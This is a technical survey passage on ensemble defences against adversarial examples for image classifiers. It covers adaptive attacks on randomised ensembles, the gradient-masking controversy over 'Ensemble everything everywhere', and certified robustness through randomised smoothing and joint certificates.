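For ADP, how iGAT assigned examples to members did matter. Accuracy under PGD was 39.63% before iGAT, 42.60% with random assignment and 46.25% with the ranking rule. It was only 41.31% when examples went to the members that handled them worst. Somewhat more than half of the gain with the ranking rule therefore came from specialisation, and the rest came from the additional training and the penalty.

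### Choosing one member for each image

If members specialise, averaging may dilute the prediction of the one that is right. *Synergy-of-Experts* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses the prediction of a single member. Each member has an additional output that estimates the probability that the member assigns to the correct class, and the ensemble chooses the member with the highest estimate. A perfect choice would be right whenever at least one member is, so it could never do worse than a majority vote, which requires at least two of three members to be right. But a perfect choice requires the correct label, so the ensemble uses the estimates instead.

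Training sends each adversarial example mostly to the member with the lowest loss on it. If $\ell_j$ is the loss of member $j$, the training loss is a smooth version of the minimum:

$$L = -\sigma \log \sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{-\ell_j/\sigma}$$

If $\sigma = 1$ and two members have losses of 0.5 and 2, the member with the lower loss receives 82% of the weight in the update. The examples come first from attacks on individual members and later from attacks on whichever member the ensemble currently selects.

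Selecting a member gives an attacker another target, since one confidently wrong member is enough to make the ensemble wrong. Cui and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks, one that lowers the selected member's estimate and one that creates a mismatch between estimates and correct predictions. At a budget of 0.03, the ensemble had 47.8% accuracy under ordinary PGD and 45.6% under the stronger adaptive attack. DVERGE and ADP, also adversarially trained, had 41.1% and 40.8% under PGD. The test used 1,000 images, so each figure has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

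Deng and Mu found the opposite order a year later. In their tests at almost the same budget, Synergy-of-Experts had an accuracy of 38.54% under PGD and 32.68% under AutoAttack, lower than both DVERGE and ADP. The comparison may be unfair, because they describe only two ways of combining outputs, averaging the probabilities or taking the highest one for each class, and neither uses the members' estimates. Taking the highest probability reduced the accuracy of Synergy-of-Experts under AutoAttack to 18.37% and that of GAL from 36.76% to 9.26%. Relying on the most confident member can therefore be dangerous without a reliable estimate of when it is right.

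### One network trained on attacks from several

The name "ensemble adversarial training" originally meant training one network on adversarial examples produced by several, as Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) did in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. The finished classifier is a single network, so its predictions gain nothing from averaging. Li and colleagues use the same name for the adversarial training of an ensemble's members.

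The method addresses a weakness of adversarial training with one-step attacks, which were used for ImageNet at the time because they took less computation. A network can reduce its loss on such attacks by becoming robust, or by making the loss curve so sharply near each image that a single gradient points in a direction that doesn't help the attack. An Inception v3 network trained this way had an error of 26.6% under a one-step attack. When Tramèr and colleagues moved each image a small random distance before computing the gradient, the error rose to 64.8%.

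A network that learns from attacks on other, fixed networks can't weaken those attacks by changing its own gradients. In each batch, Tramèr and colleagues took the adversarial examples either from the network in training or from one of the fixed networks, chosen at random. They tested the result with a budget of 16/256 and attacks from networks that had played no part in training:

| Inception v3 trained with | Clean error | One-step attack on itself | Worst transfer attack |
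|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Attacks on itself | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Attacks on itself and two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Attacks on itself and three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |

Using two fixed networks lowered the error under the worst transfer attack by almost seven points, but adding a third hardly helped. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the benefit comes mainly from separating the attacks from the network being trained, and much less from the variety of the attacks. Their larger network, an Inception ResNet v2, won the first round of a 2017 competition in which attackers could not see the defences. Neither it nor the Inception v3 networks resisted iterated white-box attacks.

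### Mixing a robust and a standard classifier

An ensemble can also recover clean accuracy by including a member trained at a small perturbation budget. Saligrama and Leclerc combined a network trained at 0.4 with one trained at 0.05. They fed the last hidden layers of both into a shared final layer and adversarially trained only that layer. This composite had 91.36% clean accuracy and 67.95% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.5. A weighted average of two such composites, four networks in total, reached 91.61% and 69.99%. This average was more robust than their ensemble of eight networks trained at 0.22, but less accurate on clean images.

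Other methods leave both classifiers intact and mix their outputs. If $g$ is the standard classifier and $h$ the robust one, the mixed probabilities are

$$q(x) = (1-\alpha)\,g(x) + \alpha\,h(x)$$

Consider a mixture that gives the robust classifier a weight of $\alpha = 0.6$ and the standard one a weight of 0.4. On a clean photograph of a cat, the robust classifier gives cat 45% and dog slightly more, but the standard one gives cat 99%, so the mixture gives cat 67% and is right. Under attack, the standard classifier may give dog 100%. If the robust one still gives cat 90%, the mixture gives cat 54% and remains right. If the robust one gives cat only 60%, the mixture gives cat 36% and is wrong, even though the robust classifier alone would have been right.

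Mixing therefore works well if the robust classifier is confident when it is right under attack and unsure when it is wrong on clean images. Mixing probabilities rather than logits also helps. An attacked standard network can produce logits for the wrong class that are large enough to outweigh the robust network's logits, but the probability it gives a class cannot exceed 100%. In an experiment with one standard and one adversarially trained network, *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off* (2023) found that mixing probabilities gave a better balance between clean accuracy and robustness than mixing logits.

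*Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) extends the idea with an additional network that adjusts the mixture. *MixedNUTS* (2024) needs no such network and no training. It passes the robust classifier's logits through a nonlinear function before mixing, to widen the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. A grid search sets the function's three constants. The function hardly changes the robust classifier's own accuracy, so the benefit comes from the altered confidence.

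On CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS had 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy, compared with 95.23% and 68.06% for an earlier mixture that used an additional mixing network. Its clean accuracy is about the same as Mądry and colleagues measured for a network with ordinary training (95.2%), and it is far more robust than their adversarially trained network. Much of that robustness comes from the ensemble's robust member, which was one of the leading models on RobustBench when MixedNUTS appeared.

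### Ensembles and larger single networks

Under AutoAttack, MixedNUTS has 69.71% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which gives an idea of what leading models could do in early 2024. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues has 44.04%, and CEAT's three small networks have 51.75%. MixedNUTS has 499.5 million parameters, while CEAT's three ResNet-20s together have fewer than one million, so these scores can't show whether it is better to use a given amount of computation for several networks or for one.

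Most studies of adversarially trained ensembles don't answer that question either. Deng and Mu, Cui and colleagues, and Li and colleagues compared their ensembles mainly with other ensembles of equally small networks. Grefenstette and colleagues compared a pair of networks with a single larger network that had as many parameters as the pair. When the pair was trained jointly, its robust accuracy was 52%, against 47% for the larger network. Training the two networks separately gave the pair the same robust accuracy as the larger network. The comparison dates from 2018, covers one architecture and one dataset, and relies on PGD. Grefenstette and colleagues also used accuracy on the test images to choose the training step at which to evaluate each model, which probably made all the figures somewhat too high.

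## Random selection of members and averaging across image scales

A randomised ensemble draws one member for each query, with fixed probabilities, and returns that member's label, so the same image can get different labels on different queries, unlike with averaging or voting. Each prediction takes no more computation than running one network. An attacker who knows every member and every probability still can't know which member will be drawn.

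Robustness here means expected accuracy. If the ensemble has a 30% chance of drawing members that an altered image fools, its expected accuracy on that image is 70%. This assumes the attacker gets a single attempt. If the attacker can resubmit the image and the ensemble draws new members each time, an ensemble with a 50% chance of answering correctly once has about a 3% chance of answering correctly five times in a row.

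Randomness had already failed as a defence for single networks. Xie and colleagues resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. They tested this defence with an attack on a small set of fixed resizings, which left an Inception v3 with 32.8% accuracy, and said an attack on a larger set was computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues broke the defence with expectation over transformation (EOT), which follows the average gradient over many random draws. An attacker can easily compute this average exactly for a randomised ensemble because it has only a few members.

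### Two members that no single perturbation fools

Suppose two linear classifiers both label an image correctly, each with a margin of 0.8. Their margin gradients have length 1 and are perpendicular, the attacker's $\ell_2$ budget is 1, and the ensemble picks one of the two classifiers at random with equal probability.

| Perturbation | Margin of member 1 | Margin of member 2 | Expected cross-entropy | Expected accuracy |
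|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 100% |
| Aimed at member 1 | −0.20 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 50% |
| Aimed halfway between the two | 0.09 | 0.09 | **0.65** | 100% |

Fooling both members at once would take a perturbation of length $0.8\sqrt{2} \approx 1.13$, which exceeds the budget. Under attack, either member alone would always fail, while the randomised ensemble is right half the time. Averaging the two members' logits requires running both members, but it does better because no allowed perturbation can push the average's margin below 0.09.

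### The game-theoretic argument

In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) modeled adversarial attacks on two-class classification as a zero-sum game between a defender, who chooses a classifier, and an attacker, who chooses a perturbation for every input. In an equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing only its own choice.

They proved that this game has no equilibrium if both sides choose deterministically. The best attack on a classifier moves inputs near the decision boundary just across it. The strip on each side of the boundary then holds only inputs from the other class, so the defender does best to swap the labels it assigns there. The attacker then does best to switch to a different attack, which gives the defender a reason to change the classifier again.

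This does not yet show that randomness helps, which is the subject of a second theorem. Take any deterministic classifier $h_1$, the best attack on it, and the classifier $h_2$ that does best against that attack. If the defender draws $h_1$ with probability $\alpha$ and $h_2$ otherwise, the best attack on the mixture achieves less than the best attack on $h_1$ alone, provided that

$$\max(\lambda,\, 1-\lambda) < \alpha < 1$$

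Here $\lambda$ is a penalty the attacker incurs for each input it alters. In a variant, the penalty depends on the distance moved. With $\lambda = 0.3$, an attacker facing only $h_1$ gains $1 - 0.3 = 0.7$ for each input that fools it. With random selection and $\alpha = 0.8$, an altered input that fools only $h_1$ gains the attacker $0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5$. If both members classify an input correctly and the attacker can fool only $h_2$, it would gain 0.2 and lose 0.3, so it leaves the input unchanged.

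The argument depends on penalising the attacker for altering inputs. At $\lambda = 0$ the condition would require $\alpha$ to exceed 1, so the theorem doesn't cover attacks such as PGD and AutoAttack, which alter inputs without penalty. It also assumes that the attacker does not randomise. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) reports that Meunier and colleagues removed the assumptions about the attacker's strategy in 2021 and found further reasons to randomise.

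Pinot and colleagues turned the theorem into a training method called boosted adversarial training (BAT). BAT trains the first member adversarially, then trains the second in the ordinary way on adversarial examples made against the first. With the first member drawn 80% of the time, the pair reached 55% expected accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031, compared with 42% for the adversarially trained network alone. Clean accuracy was 80% for the pair and 83% for the single network. On CIFAR-100, the pair reached 40% accuracy under attack, compared with 26% for the single network.

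### Why PGD misses the weak points

Those tests used PGD on the exact expected loss, an attack that Dbouk and Shanbhag call adaptive PGD. This attack can fail because a higher expected loss does not always mean a lower expected accuracy. In the example with two linear classifiers, the perturbation halfway between the members has the highest expected cross-entropy but fools neither. PGD that starts from the original image moves directly to this perturbation because both gradients contribute equally.

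Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that this is a general flaw. For linear members $f_i(x) = w_i^{\top}x + b_i$ with draw probabilities $\alpha_i$, the gradient of the expected loss is

$$g = -y\sum_{i=1}^{M}\alpha_i\lambda_i w_i$$

where $y$ is 1 or −1 and each $\lambda_i$ lies between 0 and 1. Every step of adaptive PGD is thus a step of ordinary PGD against a single classifier whose weights are a blend of the members' weights. That classifier may not be in the ensemble at all, and fooling it may fool no member. If the gradients cancel, the attack can also stop moving altogether, so training methods that push gradients apart can produce robustness that exists only under this attack.

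A more thorough search made adaptive PGD slightly less effective against a BAT pair of ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10. The pair's accuracy was 61.10% under the basic attack, 62.80% when the attack used a random start, and 62.95% when it used ten restarts and kept the perturbation with the highest expected loss.

### The ARC attack

Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack, ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers), goes through the members one at a time and checks accuracy instead of loss. For linear members it works as follows:

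1. Start with no perturbation, and rank the members by how often the ensemble draws them.
2. For the next member, find the shortest way across its decision boundary, with direction $g_i$.
3. If that boundary is within the budget, add enough of $g_i$ to the current perturbation $\delta$ to fool this member, then rescale the result to the full budget:

$$\hat\delta = \gamma\,(\delta + \beta g_i)$$

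4. Keep $\hat\delta$ if the ensemble's expected accuracy does not rise. Otherwise go back to $\delta$, and continue with the next member.

In the two-member example, the first pass through these steps fools member 1 and halves the expected accuracy to 50%. Changing the perturbation to fool member 2 would make member 1 correct again, so the accuracy stays at 50%, the lowest that any allowed perturbation can achieve.

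Neural networks are not linear, so ARC approximates each member by a linear function around the current image, finds the nearest boundary with any other class, and takes a small step. It repeats this process many times. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that, for linear members and two classes, ARC always finds an adversarial perturbation if one exists and all members classify the clean input correctly. It may still miss the most damaging one.

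They trained BAT pairs with five architectures on CIFAR-10 and attacked them at a budget of 8/255:

| Architecture | One adversarially trained network, PGD | BAT pair, adaptive PGD | BAT pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.23% | 59.27% | 44.59% |
| VGG-16 | 49.02% | 57.82% | 42.93% |
| ResNet-18 | 51.73% | 61.61% | 47.43% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |

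Every pair appeared more robust than the single network under adaptive PGD but was less robust under ARC. The same reversal occurred with $\ell_2$ attacks and on three other datasets. On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, accuracy fell from 35.92% under adaptive PGD to 19.54% under ARC, compared with 24.33% for the single network.

The single networks were attacked only with PGD, which might have overstated their robustness. But Dbouk and Shanbhag also varied the probability of drawing each member and attacked each version of the ensemble with ARC. Accuracy was always highest when the ensemble drew the adversarially trained member every time, which made it equivalent to that single network.

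Members trained with DVERGE did worse. Each of three such ResNet-20s kept about 87% accuracy on adversarial examples made against the others, but none was robust to attacks on itself. An ensemble that picked one of the three at random, with equal probability, had 43.36% accuracy under adaptive PGD and 14.88% under ARC.

### When a random draw helps

A simple count explains these results. Take two members that the ensemble draws equally often, and images that both classify correctly without an attack. Let $a$ be the share of images on which both members withstand every allowed perturbation, $b_1$ the share on which only member 1 does, and $b_2$ the share on which only member 2 does. Let $c$ be the share on which the attacker can fool either member but never both with the same perturbation. Under the best attack, the expected accuracy is

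$$a + \tfrac{1}{2}(b_1 + b_2 + c)$$

Member 1 alone has accuracy $a + b_1$, so the random draw is more accurate only if $b_2 + c > b_1$. The members should therefore be about equally robust, and there should be many images on which they share no adversarial example.

BAT pairs fail on both counts. Their second member has had only ordinary training, so $b_1$ is large and $b_2$ is close to zero. The best probability of drawing the first member, chosen with adaptive PGD, was about 0.9. If the second member contributed nothing under attack, the ResNet-20 pair's accuracy would be 41.1%, nine tenths of the single network's. Its measured accuracy under ARC was 40.71%. The same calculation comes within two percentage points of the ARC result for the other four architectures.

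Even where a random draw beats each member, a deterministic rule can do at least as well if there are two classes and attacks carry no penalty. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the randomised ensemble answers "class 1". For an input from class 1, the best attack lowers $p(x)$ to a minimum $p_{\min}$, so the expected error is $1 - p_{\min}$. A deterministic classifier that answers "class 1" whenever $p(x)$ exceeds a threshold $t$ fails on this input under attack exactly when $p_{\min} \le t$. If $t$ is picked uniformly between 0 and 1, that happens with probability $1 - p_{\min}$, the same as the error of the random draw. The argument for class 2 is symmetric. Averaged over all thresholds, the deterministic classifiers are therefore as robust as the randomised ensemble, so at least one of them is at least as robust.

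This doesn't contradict Pinot and colleagues, because their attacker is penalized for each altered input and so ignores attacks with a small chance of success. But it does mean that in two-class tasks where attacks carry no penalty, the lasting advantage of a random draw is that it takes less computation than the threshold rule, which has to run every member.

*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a practical way to remove randomness from a classifier. The developer draws the random choices $t$ times in advance, then classifies each input by majority vote over the $t$ resulting classifiers. If $t$ grows with the logarithm of the number of possible attacks, then with high probability the vote's loss under attack is closely related to that of the random classifier. With many draws, the vote is wrong on roughly those inputs where the random classifier is wrong more than half the time.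 The share of such inputs is at most twice the random classifier's average error.

### A randomised ensemble that AutoAttack cannot break

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, built an ensemble with 90.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The leading RobustBench model they compared it with had 71.1%. Another attack reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 18.2%, so they did not claim to have made a robust classifier.

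Each of the three members is an adversarially trained classifier with a small denoising network in front of it. Boytsov and colleagues froze the classifier and trained only the denoiser, for at most one pass through the data and with a tiny learning rate. Although the denoiser hardly changes the image and is fully differentiable, the gradient passed back through it is almost useless to an attacker. The researchers don't explain why such brief training has this effect, but they observed it on three datasets and with several architectures.

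They ran AutoAttack's components one after another on 500 images:

| Accuracy after | One network with denoiser | Random draw from three |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95.2% | 94.4% |
| Gradient attacks | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| Square Attack as well | 41.0% | 90.8% |
| Separate test: examples made without the denoiser | 15.2% | 18.2% |

The gradient attacks failed against the single network, but Square Attack, the random search that AutoAttack includes for such cases, succeeded. Drawing members at random made Square Attack ineffective too, because it keeps a change to the image if the loss rises, and in a randomised ensemble the loss may rise only because a different member was drawn. Even for three ordinary ResNet-18s without denoisers, the random draw raised accuracy under Square Attack from 1% to 76%, although plain PGD still reduced accuracy to 2%.

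Boytsov and colleagues succeeded with a simple attack. Since the denoiser leaves the image almost unchanged, they removed it, made adversarial examples against the classifiers alone, and gave these to the complete ensemble. An automatic test can't do this because the attack requires knowing what each part of the model is for.

AutoAttack can work on randomised ensembles when the members don't mask their gradients. Boytsov and colleagues combined three adversarially trained networks with different architectures and no denoisers. PGD left this ensemble with 64% to 67% accuracy, depending on the training budget, while AutoAttack left 29% to 47%, slightly less than the members' average under PGD. RobustBench doesn't accept randomised models, but AutoAttack still runs on them. It prints a warning, which Boytsov and colleagues call easy to miss, and suggests a version for randomised models that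 contains only gradient attacks.

### Several scales and several layers in one network

The version for randomised models also produced the first robustness figures for "Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence whose members are layers of one network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) took the idea for this defence from human vision, in which the eye constantly makes small movements and most of the visual field is blurred.

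The defence makes four copies of each image, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels per side. It adds random noise to each copy, shifts it by up to three pixels, slightly alters its contrast and colour, and enlarges it to full size. It then stacks the copies into a single input with 12 colour channels instead of three. Fort and Lakshminarayanan fine-tuned a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet to classify these stacks.

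Next, they trained a linear classifier on the output of each intermediate layer. An attack that made an ordinary ResNet-152 mistake one class for another mostly changed the predictions of the last few layers, while earlier layers still predicted the original class. Attacks on early or middle layers likewise mainly affected predictions at or near the attacked layer. They therefore treated the layers as members of an ensemble, although this evidence again comes only from transfer tests.

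The defence combines the layers with a rule called CrossMax. If $z_{i,k}$ is the logit from layer $i$ for class $k$, the rule computes

$$u_{i,k} = z_{i,k} - \max_{k'} z_{i,k'}, \qquad v_{i,k} = u_{i,k} - \max_{i'} u_{i',k}$$

and gives each class its third-highest value of $v_{i,k}$ across layers. For an ensemble of equally good networks it uses the median instead. The class with the largest result wins. In this example with three members and the median, an attacker has pushed one member very far towards "dog":

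| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1, logits | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Member 2, logits | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Member 3, logits | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Average logit | 2.3 | **4.7** | 0.7 |
| Member 1, after both subtractions | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Member 2, after both subtractions | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Member 3, after both subtractions | −12 | 0 | −11 |
| CrossMax (median) | **0** | −2 | −3 |

Unlike a plain average, CrossMax doesn't let one extreme member determine the result. But it also hides information from a gradient attack. Raising member 3's logit for "dog" from 12 to 13 changes none of the three medians, so the gradient with respect to that logit is zero. When the ranking of the members changes, the gradient switches abruptly to a different member.

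Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported these accuracies at a budget of 8/255, without any adversarial training:

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Four resolutions, last layer only | 41.44% | 25.00% |
| Four resolutions, layers combined | 53.12% | 46.29% |
| Three such networks combined | 71.88% | 48.16% |
| Best model on RobustBench at the time | 73.71% | 42.67% |

Adding light adversarial training raised the best results to 78.13% on CIFAR-10 and 51.28% on CIFAR-100, both of which would have been records. The CIFAR-10 tests used only 128 images, so an accuracy of 72% has a standard error of about four points. The paper also lists lower accuracies for the individual attacks, such as 37.32% for the three combined networks on CIFAR-100. The higher figures apparently come from classifying the attacked images again with fresh noise. By the lower figures, the defence without adversarial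 training would not have ranked first on CIFAR-100.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan thought CrossMax was very unlikely to be masking gradients. They pointed out that attacks on their model produced changes people could interpret, such as recognisable features of the target class, and hypothesised that models with this property are robust.

### The re-evaluation and its correction

In November 2024, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues reported in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that the defence had almost no robustness. They trained it with the public code and found several signs that the original attacks had failed to search properly for adversarial examples.

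They first plotted the loss around an image and found many sharp spikes, which mostly disappeared when they fixed the random noise and shifts. They then retrained the last layer so that every input was guaranteed to have an adversarial example within the budget. The original attack should have found one every time but did so in only 60% of cases.

The third sign came from the attack itself. PGD aimed directly at the defence did less damage than PGD aimed at a copy that averaged the layers' logits instead of using CrossMax. As in the tests by Strauss and colleagues, this suggests that the direct search was going wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore built their examples on the averaged copy, averaged the gradients over the randomness, and finished with extra steps and restarts on the real defence:

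| Accuracy on 100 test images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Examples from the averaged copy | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Full attack, as first posted | 3.5% | 0.3% |
| Full attack, corrected | 11% | 14% |

The first version of the full attack exceeded the perturbation limit of 8/255. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) traced the mistake to the final stage, which ran up to 20 rounds. Each round stayed within 8/255 of its starting image, but started from the previous round's output instead of the original image. The perturbation reached about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three, and could in principle grow to 160/255. Zhang and Tramèr, the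 attack paper's first and senior authors, acknowledged the error in December 2024. The revised paper, now called *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, gives the corrected figures.

The correction changes how far accuracy falls, but the evidence for gradient masking still holds. The attack on the averaged copy comes before the repeated rounds, so the mistake should not have affected it, and this attack had already cut accuracy to about half of that measured with AutoAttack. The corrected accuracy of 14% on CIFAR-100 is also below the 22.29% that Dbouk and Shanbhag measured under PGD for a single small, adversarially trained ResNet-20.

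In a January 2025 reply, Fort maintains that the defence is meaningfully robust. He tested a stronger version, which combines all 54 layers of a ResNet-152, with his own properly limited attack. He reports a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 but does not state how many images he tested. If the true value is not far above 20%, it is also less than half of the 46.29% first reported for one network with combined layers.

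He also questions whether every successful attack should count against the classifier. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed the audience two altered images, a house that the model labelled as a road and a sea that it labelled as a mountain. Most people chose the same labels as the model from a short list of classes. If a perturbation changes what an image looks like, the new label is arguably correct. But two images and a short list of answers can't show how often this happens. The best adversarially trained model on RobustBench still classified 42.67% of CIFAR-100 images correctly under AutoAttack with the same perturbation budget, so ambiguous images probably explain only a small part of the defence's losses.

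## What can be proved about an ensemble's robustness

Accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst possible attack, because better attacks can only lower it. Certificates supply the lower bound. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated radius changes the prediction for a particular input. Certified accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least $r$.

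### A vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing can produce a certificate of robustness for any classifier. It makes many copies of an image and adds random Gaussian noise to each, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel value. It then runs the classifier on all the copies and returns the most common label, so one network supplies all the votes.

Let $p$ be the probability that the network gives the winning label to a noisy copy, so that all other labels together have probability $1-p$. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length below

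$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result of the vote. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.25$, raising $p$ from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the radius from 0.21 to 0.32.

The formula describes the worst case, in which the network's decision boundary is a flat plane. If a share $p$ of the noisy copies falls on the correct side, the image lies $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the plane. A perturbation moves the image and its noisy copies together, and the correct label loses its majority only when the image reaches the plane. No other boundary with the same $p$ allows a smaller perturbation to remove that majority.

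For a large network, $p$ has to be estimated by sampling. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) uses 100 noisy copies to determine the winning label and another 100,000 to compute a lower bound on $p$ that holds with 99.9% confidence. If this bound is not above one half, the classifier abstains. Even when all 100,000 copies agree, the bound is only 99.993%, which limits the radius to about $3.8\sigma$. More noise permits a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify.

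### Why averaging enlarges the radius

Horváth and colleagues replaced the single network in this procedure with an average of the logits of several networks that differed only in the randomness of their training. Averaging leaves the mean margin under noise about the same but reduces its variance, by the same formula as for correlated errors on clean data. If the margin is roughly normally distributed and its mean is positive, the lower variance puts fewer noisy copies on the wrong side of the boundary. For example, if the networks' responses to the noise have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten networks raises $p$ from 0.80 to 0.87, which increases the certified radius from 0.21 to 0.28 at $\sigma = 0.25$. If the mean margin is negative, averaging causes the ensemble to misclassify more of the noisy copies.

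The linear model of attacks predicts the same gain. When noise changes the margins of two linear classifiers, the correlation between the changes equals the cosine of the angle between the classifiers' gradients.

Sampling more noisy copies of an image can't replace averaging networks, because it only makes the estimate of $p$ more precise. In an example that Horváth and colleagues modelled on one image, going from one network to 50 increased the expected radius by 191%, while drawing 50 times as many noisy copies for one network increased it by 28%.

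The tests used ensembles of ten ResNet-110s on CIFAR-10 with $\sigma = 0.5$. "Gaussian" training uses noisy images, "Consistency" also rewards stable predictions across noisy copies, and "SmoothAdv" adds adversarial training.

| Training | Networks | Average radius | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1 | 0.535 | 42.2% | 22.0% | 10.8% |
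| Gaussian | 10 | 0.648 | 49.8% | 29.8% | 15.0% |
| Consistency | 1 | 0.708 | 48.8% | 36.0% | 22.4% |
| Consistency | 10 | 0.756 | 49.4% | 38.6% | 26.2% |
| SmoothAdv | 1 | 0.707 | 46.0% | 37.2% | 28.0% |
| SmoothAdv | 10 | 0.730 | 45.8% | 38.8% | 30.4% |

The average radius increased by 21% with Gaussian training but by 3% with SmoothAdv. Better training already makes each network respond steadily to noise, which leaves less variance for the ensemble to remove. The tests used 500 images, so the small drop for SmoothAdv at radius 0.5 amounts to one image. On ImageNet, combining three Consistency-trained ResNet-50s raised the average radius from 1.022 to 1.108 at $\sigma = 1$.

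Most of the improvement came from the first three to five networks. With Gaussian training, three ResNet-20s had a larger average radius than one ResNet-110, although together they had 47% as many parameters.

Certifying one image with ten networks and 100,000 copies takes a million network evaluations. To reduce this, Horváth and colleagues fixed the target radius in advance, sampled in stages, and stopped once the answer was clear. They also skipped the remaining networks whenever the first five agreed. Together, these changes made certifying the ten-network ensemble 10 to 67 times faster, so it took no longer than the standard procedure takes for one network. Sampling in stages also makes certifying a single network up to 34 times faster.

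### Whether one perturbation can fool every member

A certificate from randomised smoothing has a small chance of being wrong, because it relies on sampling. Other methods bound a network's output over all allowed perturbations and give a certificate with no such chance of error. Jonas and Evans (2020), in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, applied these methods to three rules for combining members:

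- **Unanimity:** the ensemble gives a label only if all members agree, and otherwise rejects the input. An attack succeeds only if one perturbation makes every member give the same wrong label.
- **Majority:** more than half of the members have to agree, and an attack has to bring that many to the same wrong label.
- **Averaging:** an attack has to change the label with the highest average output.

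A simple approach is to certify each member separately. If the ensemble answers only when all members agree, one certified member is enough, because its correct answer prevents a unanimous wrong one. Under majority voting, more than half of the members need certificates. This approach can miss robust ensembles, because the members may all be vulnerable but share no adversarial example.

Averaging avoids the problem because it only adds a linear layer, so a certifier can treat the whole ensemble as one network. Jonas and Evans proved that a certificate for the average also covers unanimity. If the correct class has a higher average score than a wrong class, at least one member must also score it higher, so the members can't all choose that wrong class. However, an attacker can still make an ensemble that requires unanimity reject an image.

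They trained each member on MNIST to resist attacks on certain digits, such as the even ones. In the ensemble of ten, every member specialised in one digit. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Ensemble | Certified, average | Clean error, average | Certified, unanimity | Clean error, unanimity | Clean digits rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, all digits | 72.7% | 5.0% | | | |
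| Two members | 78.1% | 3.0% | 77.3% | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Five members | 85.3% | 1.7% | 84.1% | 0.3% | 8.1% |
| Ten members | 85.6% | 1.5% | 85.4% | 0.1% | 9.7% |

Specialisation probably explains much of the gain. The specialist for the digit 3 had certificates for 84.2% of the threes but only 8.5% of all test digits. Specialisation also explains why certifying the members separately gave almost no certificates for majority votes of five, since usually only one of the five was trained to protect a given digit. Jonas and Evans did not compare the ensembles with a larger single network.

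These methods work only for very small networks. An exact method based on integer programming handled networks with two or three layers, with a time limit of 240 seconds per digit. The results in the table come from networks with five layers, tested with a faster method that overestimates what an attacker can do.

Deterministic certificates for ensembles also exist for CIFAR-10, but with a large loss of accuracy. *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019) introduced RobBoost, which chooses the members' weights to maximise a lower bound on the margin. Its CIFAR networks, totalling 10 MB, did better than a single 40 MB network, but that single network misclassified 71.33% of clean images.

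Certificates for the members don't carry over to every combination rule. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (2022) concerns ensembles that try certified classifiers one after another. Suppose such an ensemble returns the first prediction that a member can certify. A small perturbation may leave member 1's label unchanged but remove its certificate. The ensemble then tries member 2, which may certify a different label.

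### When an ensemble is more robust than its members

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, derived conditions for an average of the members' probabilities to be robust. Let $\bar m$ be the average gap between the probabilities of the correct class and a rival, and $\bar g$ the gradient of that gap. Let $\beta$ limit how quickly the gradient of any class probability changes. The ensemble is robust within an $\ell_2$ radius of $r$ if, for every rival class,

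$$r\,\|\bar g\| + \beta r^2 \le \bar m$$

The first term is the most that an attacker could achieve if the ensemble were linear, and the second allows for curvature. If the ensemble is robust, the same inequality must hold with a minus sign before $\beta r^2$. If the inequality holds only with the minus sign, the theorem doesn't establish whether the ensemble is robust.
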